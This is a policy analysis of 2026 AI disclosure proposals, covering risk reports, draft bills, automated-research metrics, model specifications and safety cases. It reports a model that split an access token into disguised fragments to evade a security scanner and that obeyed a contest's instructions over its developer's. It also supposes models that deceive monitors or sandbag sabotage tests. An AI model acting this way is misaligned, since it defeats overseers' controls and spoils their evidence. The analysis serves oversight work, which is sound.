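The framework also leaves out research automation. It lists two kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models acting autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. The second would cover a model that secretly sabotaged its developer's research, but neither would cover a model that did most of the research as instructed, however much it sped up the work.

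Anthropic's own policy already had a threshold for automated AI research, so the company knew about the subject. A developer could voluntarily include a similar threshold in its framework, and the ban on false statements would then apply to that threshold. The developer could also drop it later through whatever process it had set for itself.

### Risk reports at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced risk reports in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company publishes these reports at intervals, so it has to report on risks even during periods without a release.

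Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows that a report of this kind can include much about internal use that a system card written mainly for customers would leave out. It describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment, monitors employees' use of them, and confines them during training and testing. One section explains how the report covers unreleased models, and the report assesses one of these, called only "Model 2", together with Mythos 5. It also concludes that, for some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic's own use of the models is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than customers' use is.

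The August report also lists changes Anthropic had made to its policy since the previous report, including a new threshold for the automation of AI research. Ball accepted, when he proposed capability notices, that a company that sets its own thresholds can move them, but readers of the risk report can at least see that the threshold has changed. The policy and the reports are still voluntary, so Anthropic could shorten the reports or stop publishing them, and its rivals do not have to follow its policy.

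### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed making risk reports compulsory for every large developer. By then the company no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published at the same time, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argued that detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later.

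Amodei thought the evidence had now arrived. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory.

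The new framework covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. The revenue figure is five times the example Anthropic gave in 2025, and the computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a capability threshold might eventually make sense.

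The framework uses the term "covered model" throughout but never defines it. Anthropic's summary says the rules should apply only to models above the computing threshold. That would create the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan described, in which a company uses one model to discover how to train the next with less computing power. The company would still be covered, but its best internal model might not be.

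Anthropic's June 2026 proposal lists four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It adds cyber operations and automated research to the July 2025 list and drops chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers would publish a safety framework, as before, and certify each year to the agency that they had complied with it. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they serve to outsiders and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". For each risk, the report would describe the relevant capabilities, the safeguards, and the remaining danger. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information.

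The system card is still tied to release, now more explicitly. A company must produce one when it offers a model "for general access", if the model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. The card must explain how internal use changes the assessment of risk, but employees may have been using the model for months by then. A company that offers a model only to selected customers would not have to produce a card, although its next risk report would have to cover the model.

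The card's wording is also ambiguous. Anthropic compares a new model with those the developer has "previously deployed", but elsewhere it uses "deploy" to include internal use. A company could therefore claim that a model it was releasing was no more capable than one its staff already used, so no card was required. A court might well reject this argument, but a bill should say "previously released".

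### Which internal models would a risk report cover?

The developer would decide whether an internal model was "substantially riskier". Anthropic does not say how much riskier is substantial, or what the model should be compared with, though it presumably means the models the developer already offers to outsiders.

Because the test concerns risk, not capability, a company could have a much stronger model internally and still leave it out. It could argue that a few vetted and monitored employees are less likely than millions of customers to build a biological weapon. That argument would be reasonable for biological weapons but is weak when applied to loss of control, where internal use can be the greater danger, as Anthropic acknowledges in its August report. The comparison also becomes less demanding as products improve. Once a company sells a model that is very good at hacking, an equally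 good internal model is no longer substantially riskier.

Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, get reasonable answers to its questions, and have access to "the developer's most capable models". The proposal doesn't limit that access to released models. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's assessment of each risk and whether the redactions were appropriate.

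This goes further than Apollo Research's plan in one respect, because the public would read an outsider's opinion of the company's internal risks. But the evaluator could not disclose confidential details, and it would learn of a model only if the company disclosed it. The company would also choose the evaluator. Anthropic worries that companies would choose the most lenient one, and suggests that an agency might rate evaluators and randomly assign the best of them in important cases.

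Penalties for a poor risk report are uncertain. The agency could seek civil penalties if a company failed to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but Anthropic does not include a missing risk report in that list. It counts a missing report as a violation under a further set of powers, which it presents as options for legislators. False statements would be illegal in any case, but leaving out a model because it is not "substantially riskier" is a judgement, and it would be hard to prove that the company made it in bad faith.

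The category for automated research is also limited to research "in key domains that could accelerate or amplify" the other three risks. Read broadly, this includes nearly all automated AI research, since better models tend to be better at hacking and harder to control. Anthropic's summary supports that reading.

But a company could reply that a model that only makes training cheaper does not itself increase any of those risks. The qualification also leaves out other kinds of harm. In Apollo's coup scenario, for instance, the models obey the people seizing power, so there is no loss of control, and there may be no biological or cyber attack.

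Even on the generous reading, a company would not have to state in its report how much of its research is done by AI systems. It would have to assess the remaining risk and discuss material changes in relevant capabilities. A careful company might include a figure to support its conclusion, and Anthropic has since published one voluntarily.

The six-month reporting interval is long for a technology that changes this fast. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported in November 2026 that METR had examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the reason was help from AI itself. At that rate, six months would contain as much progress as a year had before. Anthropic wrote that reports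 might need to be more frequent if progress accelerated, but it did not propose a rule for deciding when.

### Incidents inside the company

A company would have to report a critical safety incident to the agency within 15 days of discovering it, or of discovering facts that give it good reason to believe one has occurred. This applies whether or not the model has been released. Incidents include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

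OpenAI's long-horizon model might have met most of that definition when it split an access token into disguised fragments to get past a scanner. This happened during an evaluation that was not designed to make it evade security. But the model openly told the user what it was doing, and OpenAI could have argued that a failed attempt to copy solutions did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. If the behaviour had counted and OpenAI had known about it by 20 May, when it announced the geometry proof, its report would have been due by 4 June, more than six weeks before it published its account. The public would still have had to wait, because incident reports would be exempt from public records laws.

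### An internal research model under both frameworks

Suppose a company exceeds all the thresholds and has trained a model it intends to use only for its own AI research. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Event | July 2025 framework | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company publishes a risk report | No such report | Next report due by 1 September |
| 15 March | Researchers start using the new model | The published safety framework must be the one in use | The published safety framework must be the one in use |
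| May | The model designs and runs most of the company's experiments | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 10 June | Staff find that the model has been deceiving its monitors | Nothing due | Report to the agency by 25 June, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| 1 August | A successor that the model helped to design replaces it | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 1 September | The risk report falls due | No such report | Must cover the successor if it is "substantially riskier" |

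Under the 2025 framework, the public could read the company's general safety rules, but the company would not have to disclose the model, its deception or the change in the company's research methods. The company would comply as long as it followed its published rules.

Under the 2026 framework, the agency might learn of the deception within 15 days. The public would wait five and a half months from the start of internal use for the risk report. That report might describe only the successor, because it has to cover models that the company "deploys" and the company would have retired the original model a month earlier. The company would still have to consider how automated research affected the other risks. An evaluator might have examined the original model, but only if it visited between March and August, because Anthropic asks for regular reviews without setting a schedule.

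A small change in wording would partly fix this. Each report could cover every model the company had used internally since the previous report, including retired models.

### From the framework to a draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft bill, which the company said represented the proposals in its June framework. But according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it was foreseeably and imminently likely to cause a disaster that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or led to losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth category in the June framework, is not among these grounds.

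The Department of Commerce would be the only federal body able to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reports, but not the six-monthly risk reports, the June framework's main provision on internal use.

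Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported that the draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had accepted federal preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. If the draft does omit risk reports on internal models, it doesn't meet that condition.

### Critics who want stronger rules

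When announcing a political donation, Anthropic (undated) called its June framework the strongest policy proposal to date from any frontier developer or policymaker. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the October draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objected that developers could pay their own evaluators. The draft allows this as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In June, Anthropic had suggested government or pooled funding to avoid the conflict of interest. When the draft became public, the company defended its contents as "sensible policies".

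Amodei asked for much more in his essay of 30 November. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wanted companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Under his proposal, regulators could block internal use as well as commercial release. Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that companies would also publicly disclose serious incidents and wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

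These principles address several of the June framework's gaps. They would require an assessment before internal use, whereas the framework allows a delay of up to six months. A company could not avoid the assessment by deciding that a new frontier model was not substantially riskier than its products. The waiting period applies directly to research automation, and Anthropic voluntarily began a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research.

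Bullock liked the essay but did not expect Anthropic to act on it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own October draft, which did not include what Amodei was now recommending. Amodei had promised to make the new principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock invited the company to prove him wrong by backing a strong bill. That is a fair test, because an essay does not require Anthropic or anyone else to disclose anything.

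Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made the more basic objection that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They argued that assessing models case by case might therefore merely give companies a stamp of approval while they carried on. The same objection applies to risk reports, although others can at least find the weak points in a report that explains its reasoning.

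A company could also satisfy the wording of the law while revealing very little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi values existing risk reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies. But he does not see how to specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and he notes that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. To address this, Anthropic proposed in June that an evaluator publish an opinion on whether the report was adequate. That would help if the evaluator was willing to criticize the company that hired it.

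### Do the rules favour large incumbents?

Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that protect its own position. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, responded to the November essay by arguing that companies with many lawyers could write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could shut it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

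Anthropic says it set its thresholds to avoid burdening start-ups whose models pose little risk. Under the June 2026 framework, a company would have obligations only if its models exceeded the computing threshold and it had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The direct costs would therefore fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and a small video company would very probably not have to file reports.

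The objection is stronger for a company about to join them, which would have to pay for evaluators, security tests and reports just as it began to compete with firms that already had all three. Anthropic would have an advantage because its framework closely follows its existing practice. If the law required licensed evaluators and only a few qualified, the newcomer might also have to wait for one. But a report every six months costs little compared with $1 billion a year in research spending, and a newcomer's internal models can be as dangerous as an incumbent's.

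Le Pogam's worry about officials applies mainly to the power to block models. In June 2026, Anthropic had suggested limits on that power, including court approval, a fixed list of violations, and equal treatment of models with similar capabilities. A legislature that still distrusted the agency could leave out the blocking power and keep the risk reports, the evaluators, and the duty to report incidents.

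## Institute for Progress: disclosing how far AI research is automated

Neither of Anthropic's frameworks would require a company to publish how much of its research is done by AI systems. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, addressed this subject in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (August 2026). In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues count any use of AI to speed up AI research as automation, but they call it full automation only when AI systems run the whole process.

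Fist and colleagues were responding to the frontier employees' July letter about pacing automated research. They thought "pacing" was too vague and gave it a narrower, conditional meaning. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would lead it to move computing power and staff from that research to new applications, safety work or society's defences. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

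Such a plan needs evidence about how far automation has gone. Fist and colleagues divide the necessary abilities into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The evidence is better for engineering, but research taste also seems to be improving. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models scored 97 per cent on the project's measure of improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time scored 23 per cent.

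It was less clear in August whether any of this was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own tests suggested that progress had become faster starting with its Mythos models, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

Fist and colleagues also draw on *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They cite its observation that each recent generation of models has taken over more research tasks from people, and its classification of the ways automation can weaken human oversight. In their own analysis, automation could cause harm in two ways: by weakening oversight, and by speeding up research so that dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared defences.

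### Five tests for a policy

Because the risks are so uncertain, Fist and colleagues looked for "low-regret" policies, which would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be fairly harmless. They wanted each policy to meet five conditions:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
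- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Disclosure does well on these tests. Companies can continue their research while reporting on it, and the information would be useful whether automation proved dangerous or disappointing. People who disagree about the danger, as Ball and Kokotajlo did, can support disclosure.

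### What companies would disclose

The report names five kinds of information, in a list that builds on findings by CSET and the Elasticity Institute.

| Information | Examples | How companies would disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| The science of AI progress | How results improve with computing power; how much progress comes from data, algorithms or further training; internal models' results on long, messy tasks | Voluntarily |
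| AI's ability at research tasks | Tests of coding, chip design, choosing and running experiments, and managing a team's work | Voluntarily |
| Each company's progress in automating its research | Computing power used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments; how often people review or intervene; changes in research staff; the gap between internal and public models | Voluntarily |
| Risk management and incidents | The company's rules, what it does to carry them out, and incidents arising from substantial automation | By law, with incident reports going to the government |
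| Model specifications | OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's Constitution | By law |

The figures on each company's automation would show how much of its research AI systems do, which a notice about a model's capabilities would not. A company can make little use of a very capable research model or rely heavily on a weaker one. Regular figures would also reveal a gradual handover of research from people to AI systems.

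According to the Institute for Progress, American law requires companies to disclose hardly anything in the first three categories. California and New York require safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but they require nothing specific to automated research.

### The case for a voluntary approach

Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and disclose their risk management and model specifications. They endorse three federal bills that would do most of this, and say that model specifications need new legislation. They rely on persuasion to get companies to disclose the science of AI and how far they have automated their research. Employees would urge their leaders to publish, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum would help make publishing normal again. Earlier examples of such publishing include OpenAI's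 2020 details of GPT-3's architecture, training method and data, and Google's detailed 2022 research on how training compute and data affect a model's abilities.

The report barely explains why the law should stop at risk management, and its answer to worries about secrecy supports going further. Fist and colleagues think most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would hardly change who is ahead, except for some new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. They consider what each company is automating a matter of "extraordinary public interest" that outweighs commercial sensitivity. If so, it is hard to see why a company should be free to withhold that information.

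A voluntary system also does badly on one of their own tests because it puts the more open company, which may well be the more cautious one too, at a disadvantage. A company that publishes candid figures helps its competitors and attracts regulators' attention, while one that publishes nothing avoids both. A legal duty to disclose would treat them alike. Their concern that a regulatory apparatus could be misused is a better argument against a mandate, but filing a few figures with an existing agency would not require much of an apparatus.

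The report asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draw up guidelines, including thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI systems do AI research. The bigger difficulty is that officials could hardly tell whether a company had crossed a threshold if it had stopped publishing the relevant figures, and a company close to the threshold would have the most reason to withhold them.

Other recommendations would partly make up for this. One of the endorsed bills would require companies to report any internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The report also recommends giving the center at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and internal deployments. Officials might then know a good deal, but the public would still depend on the companies for information.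 Whistleblower protection would be of limited use because an employee would generally need to suspect a danger or a violation of the law, and automating research is not illegal.

The report lets companies choose whether to disclose the information most relevant to internal research automation. There is a respectable argument for this, at least for now, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure automation. A law that required the wrong measure could give companies a number to improve without revealing much about how automated their research is.

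### Ways to measure automation

Counting code is the easiest way to measure how far AI research is automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But AI may write longer code than a person would, or code for experiments that produce nothing useful, so this figure may overstate the gain in research progress.

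A controlled trial compares work done with and without AI. In early 2025 METR found that open-source software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. In its follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less. Both results were consistent with no gain. METR thought the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial may have been the ones that AI helped most.

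Companies can also survey their staff. In its May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about the speed of people's work and the value of what they produced, since someone can use AI to finish many more tasks that hardly matter. Survey answers are often unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

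The measures can therefore differ enormously even when everyone reports honestly, which is a reason not to write a single measure into law. A law could instead require each company to publish its best estimate, explain its method and keep the method stable enough for readers to compare its reports over time.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published figures much like those the Institute for Progress had asked for. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains the most important intermediate levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

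Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model might overrate another model's work, and Slack messages may be a poor record of who had the important idea.

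Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the company was working. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, if Claude spends much of its time on experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run.

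Anthropic also disclosed how it monitors its AI agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions from August that Anthropic analysed. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. These figures indicate the scale of supervision, but not how many harmful actions both systems missed.

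In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power for safety work, or 12 per cent counting only AI-driven research. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research takes a lot of people's time but little computing power. It said it would keep publishing these measurements, and plans to have independent evaluators monitor the main ones.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

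Eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

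The two announcements don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has automated more. OpenAI's claim is mainly about how difficult a task its system can do, while Anthropic's index is about how much of the company's work AI does. OpenAI's system could be a very good intern that handles a small share of the company's research, and Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's work by doing many short tasks. Both companies also measured themselves.

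The Institute for Progress list would help here because companies would report the scale and sophistication of the tasks they give to AI, and how often people step in. But unless they agree on definitions, each company will probably choose the ones that suit it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is very rough, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. With great uncertainty, it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, although Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

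Staff using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls and interviews, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

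METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, measured on Anthropic's version of a broad index of test scores. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within METR's margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with only the public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. The Institute for Progress would let companies keep some information private, including the gap between their internal and public models.

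METR's access also showed how much a voluntary report can leave out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". The public version is more reassuring, though the two do not contradict each other. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

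Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and increase the danger by helping other companies go faster.

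That is a serious objection to publishing everything about automated research. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to publish the results, since Anthropic let METR report the overall rate of acceleration, a rough estimate of AI's contribution and the effect of including unreleased models. A law could require every large developer to publish that much and to show the supporting evidence to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or an outside evaluator. The public would then get comparable information about companies that would not have invited METR to review them.

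## Publishing model specifications and safety cases

In their 2024 plan, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish their model specifications, which describe what they train their models to do, and their safety cases, which explain why they think the models are safe to use. Even an accurate figure for research automation would provide neither, since it only measures how much work a company gives its models. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications, and OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026.

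### Reasons for publishing specifications

Ball and Kokotajlo gave three reasons in TIME for publishing model specifications. Users could tell whether a model's strange behaviour was a fault or what its developer intended, and researchers could collect the faults and learn from them. People would also notice problems sooner, much as opening a program's code to inspection tends to make it more secure. Their most important reason was democratic. They thought that as powerful AI spreads through the economy and government, people deserve to know what goals and principles companies train it to follow.

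The first reason looks weaker for an internal model, since its only users are employees who can ask a colleague what the company intended. But outsiders need the specification once they hear that something has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI's long-horizon model followed a contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's when it posted its code on GitHub. Under the chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text that a model finds in a file or on a web page has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction, such as a user's, gives it some. If the model found the contest's instructions in such text, and if the Model Spec applied to the model, a reader could tell without waiting for OpenAI to explain that the model had misbehaved.

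Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress added that specifications help outsiders understand how a model behaves when it does AI research, and argued that Congress should therefore require companies to publish them. They did not propose that companies write a specification for every internal model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 sample rule covered only models available to the public. A law that only required companies to publish the specifications they have would let a company use an internal model that has none.

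### Which models OpenAI's specification covers

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec describes the intended behaviour of "the models that power OpenAI's products, including the API platform". The API lets other businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gave much the same scope in March, describing the document as a guide to behaviour across ChatGPT and the API. On this wording, the Model Spec covers a specialised model only if it powers a product, however capable the model is. OpenAI's long-horizon model was still unreleased in July 2026.

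One part of the document has a wider scope, committing OpenAI to a few "red-line principles" across "all deployments" of its models. Under these principles, for example, nobody should use the models to help make biological weapons or carry out mass surveillance, and humanity should control how AI behaves. If deployment includes internal use, the principles apply to OpenAI's own staff and would rule out most of what happens in Apollo Research's coup scenario. But they are far too general for an outsider to work out from them what a research agent should do when a security scanner blocks its work.

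The definitions of user and developer are also written for customers. A user is someone who uses an OpenAI product or an application another company has built on its API. A developer is a customer of the API, although OpenAI sometimes takes that role itself. On a plain reading, a researcher who gives an unreleased agent a week of experiments to run is neither a user nor a developer.

Even if the Model Spec did apply, outsiders could not be sure which of its rules were in force. OpenAI can change some rules through system messages that customers may never see. Customers may still notice the effects, but an internal model has no customers to notice them. System messages cannot override the most basic rules, which OpenAI calls root rules, but the company could train an internal model without them, as developers do when they make a helpful-only model. OpenAI also warns that the public version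 of the Model Spec may omit some details and that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document about risk, covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI could extend its document about model behaviour to some internal models too.

If a law required companies to publish documents like the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution but did not specify which models the documents must cover, each company would decide that for itself.

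### Rules for a research agent

A specification for a public chatbot covers matters such as when to refuse a request, how to discuss politics, and whether a business may change the model's tone. Some of its rules are just as useful when a company uses the model internally. For example, OpenAI wants models to take extra care before an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a file, and to ask questions when a task is unclear.

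A research agent will also face decisions that rarely arise in a chat. It may have to edit the software that monitors it, or choose training data that will shape its successor's goals. It needs guidance on how much computing power it can use without asking, and whether to report another agent that breaks the rules. Long tasks make such decisions more frequent. OpenAI observed in its July account of the long-horizon model that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

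OpenAI has standards for internal models that a product specification does not reveal. Before it gave more of its staff access to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation, so someone had to decide what behaviour would count as a pass. Guo and Wolfe's tests measure how well models follow the Model Spec, and a disclosure rule could require similar results for internal models too.

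A rule could close most of the gap without forcing a company to reveal that a particular model exists. It would require the company to state which specification governs the models its staff use for research, and to list any departures from the public version. People would then know if the company had trained its research agents to obey instructions that a customer's model would refuse.

### How a safety case works

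A specification describes how a company wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, address that possibility. Engineers have long used them in other safety-critical industries. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, thinks a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

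A safety case has a main claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. For example, a hypothetical company might want 200 of its researchers to use a new model as an assistant that writes training code and runs experiments. Its main claim would be that, over the next three months, this use is very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe through escape or sabotage.

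| Smaller claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave the research cluster | Testers had copies of the model attack the cluster's defences for two weeks, and every attempt failed | A longer or cleverer attack might succeed |
| A monitor would catch a first attempt at sabotage | Staff told the model to hide sabotage in its code 300 times, and the monitor caught it every time | The model may have held back during the tests |
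| The company would stop the model before it tried again | In drills, staff cut off the model's access within minutes | A real alert might look like a false alarm |

The argument matters as much as the evidence. If a monitor catches 300 attempts out of 300, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 1 in 100. A model that made 100 separate attempts against a monitor with a 1 per cent miss rate would still have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. But if, as the third claim states, the company stops the model as soon as the monitor catches it, sabotage succeeds only when the monitor misses the first attempt, which happens 1 per cent of the time.

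All of this assumes that the model tried as hard in the tests as it would in a real sabotage attempt. A scheming model might write clumsy sabotage when it suspected a test, and the 300 successes would then be very weak evidence. Readers who see the whole safety case can find that assumption and ask what the company did about it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A company can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The example relies on controls, so it is meant to hold even if the model is untrustworthy. The argument from inability is the simplest, but companies will no longer be able to make it as their models improve.

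A safety case covers only "a particular training or deployment context", as the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* puts it. The company in the example would therefore need a new one if it later let its model design most of the experiments or train a successor unsupervised. Each published case would have to describe the work the company had given the model, so it would reveal something about research automation that a notice of the model's capabilities would not.

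### Publication without approval

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's plan, companies would publish redacted safety cases, which no regulator would have to approve. Scientists and the public would read and criticise them. Kokotajlo later proposed organising this criticism through continual updates and public comments.

Nobody could reject a safety case, so a company with a poor one could proceed anyway. This is a serious weakness if the danger is immediate, but it also makes the proposal much easier for opponents of regulation to accept. The article also sets no date for publication, so publication could come well after internal use began.

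*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published the same month, ties safety cases more closely to the decision to begin internal use. It counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment and notes that safety cases can inform decisions about internal deployment. A rule based on this approach would require a company to finish its safety case before its researchers started relying on the model.

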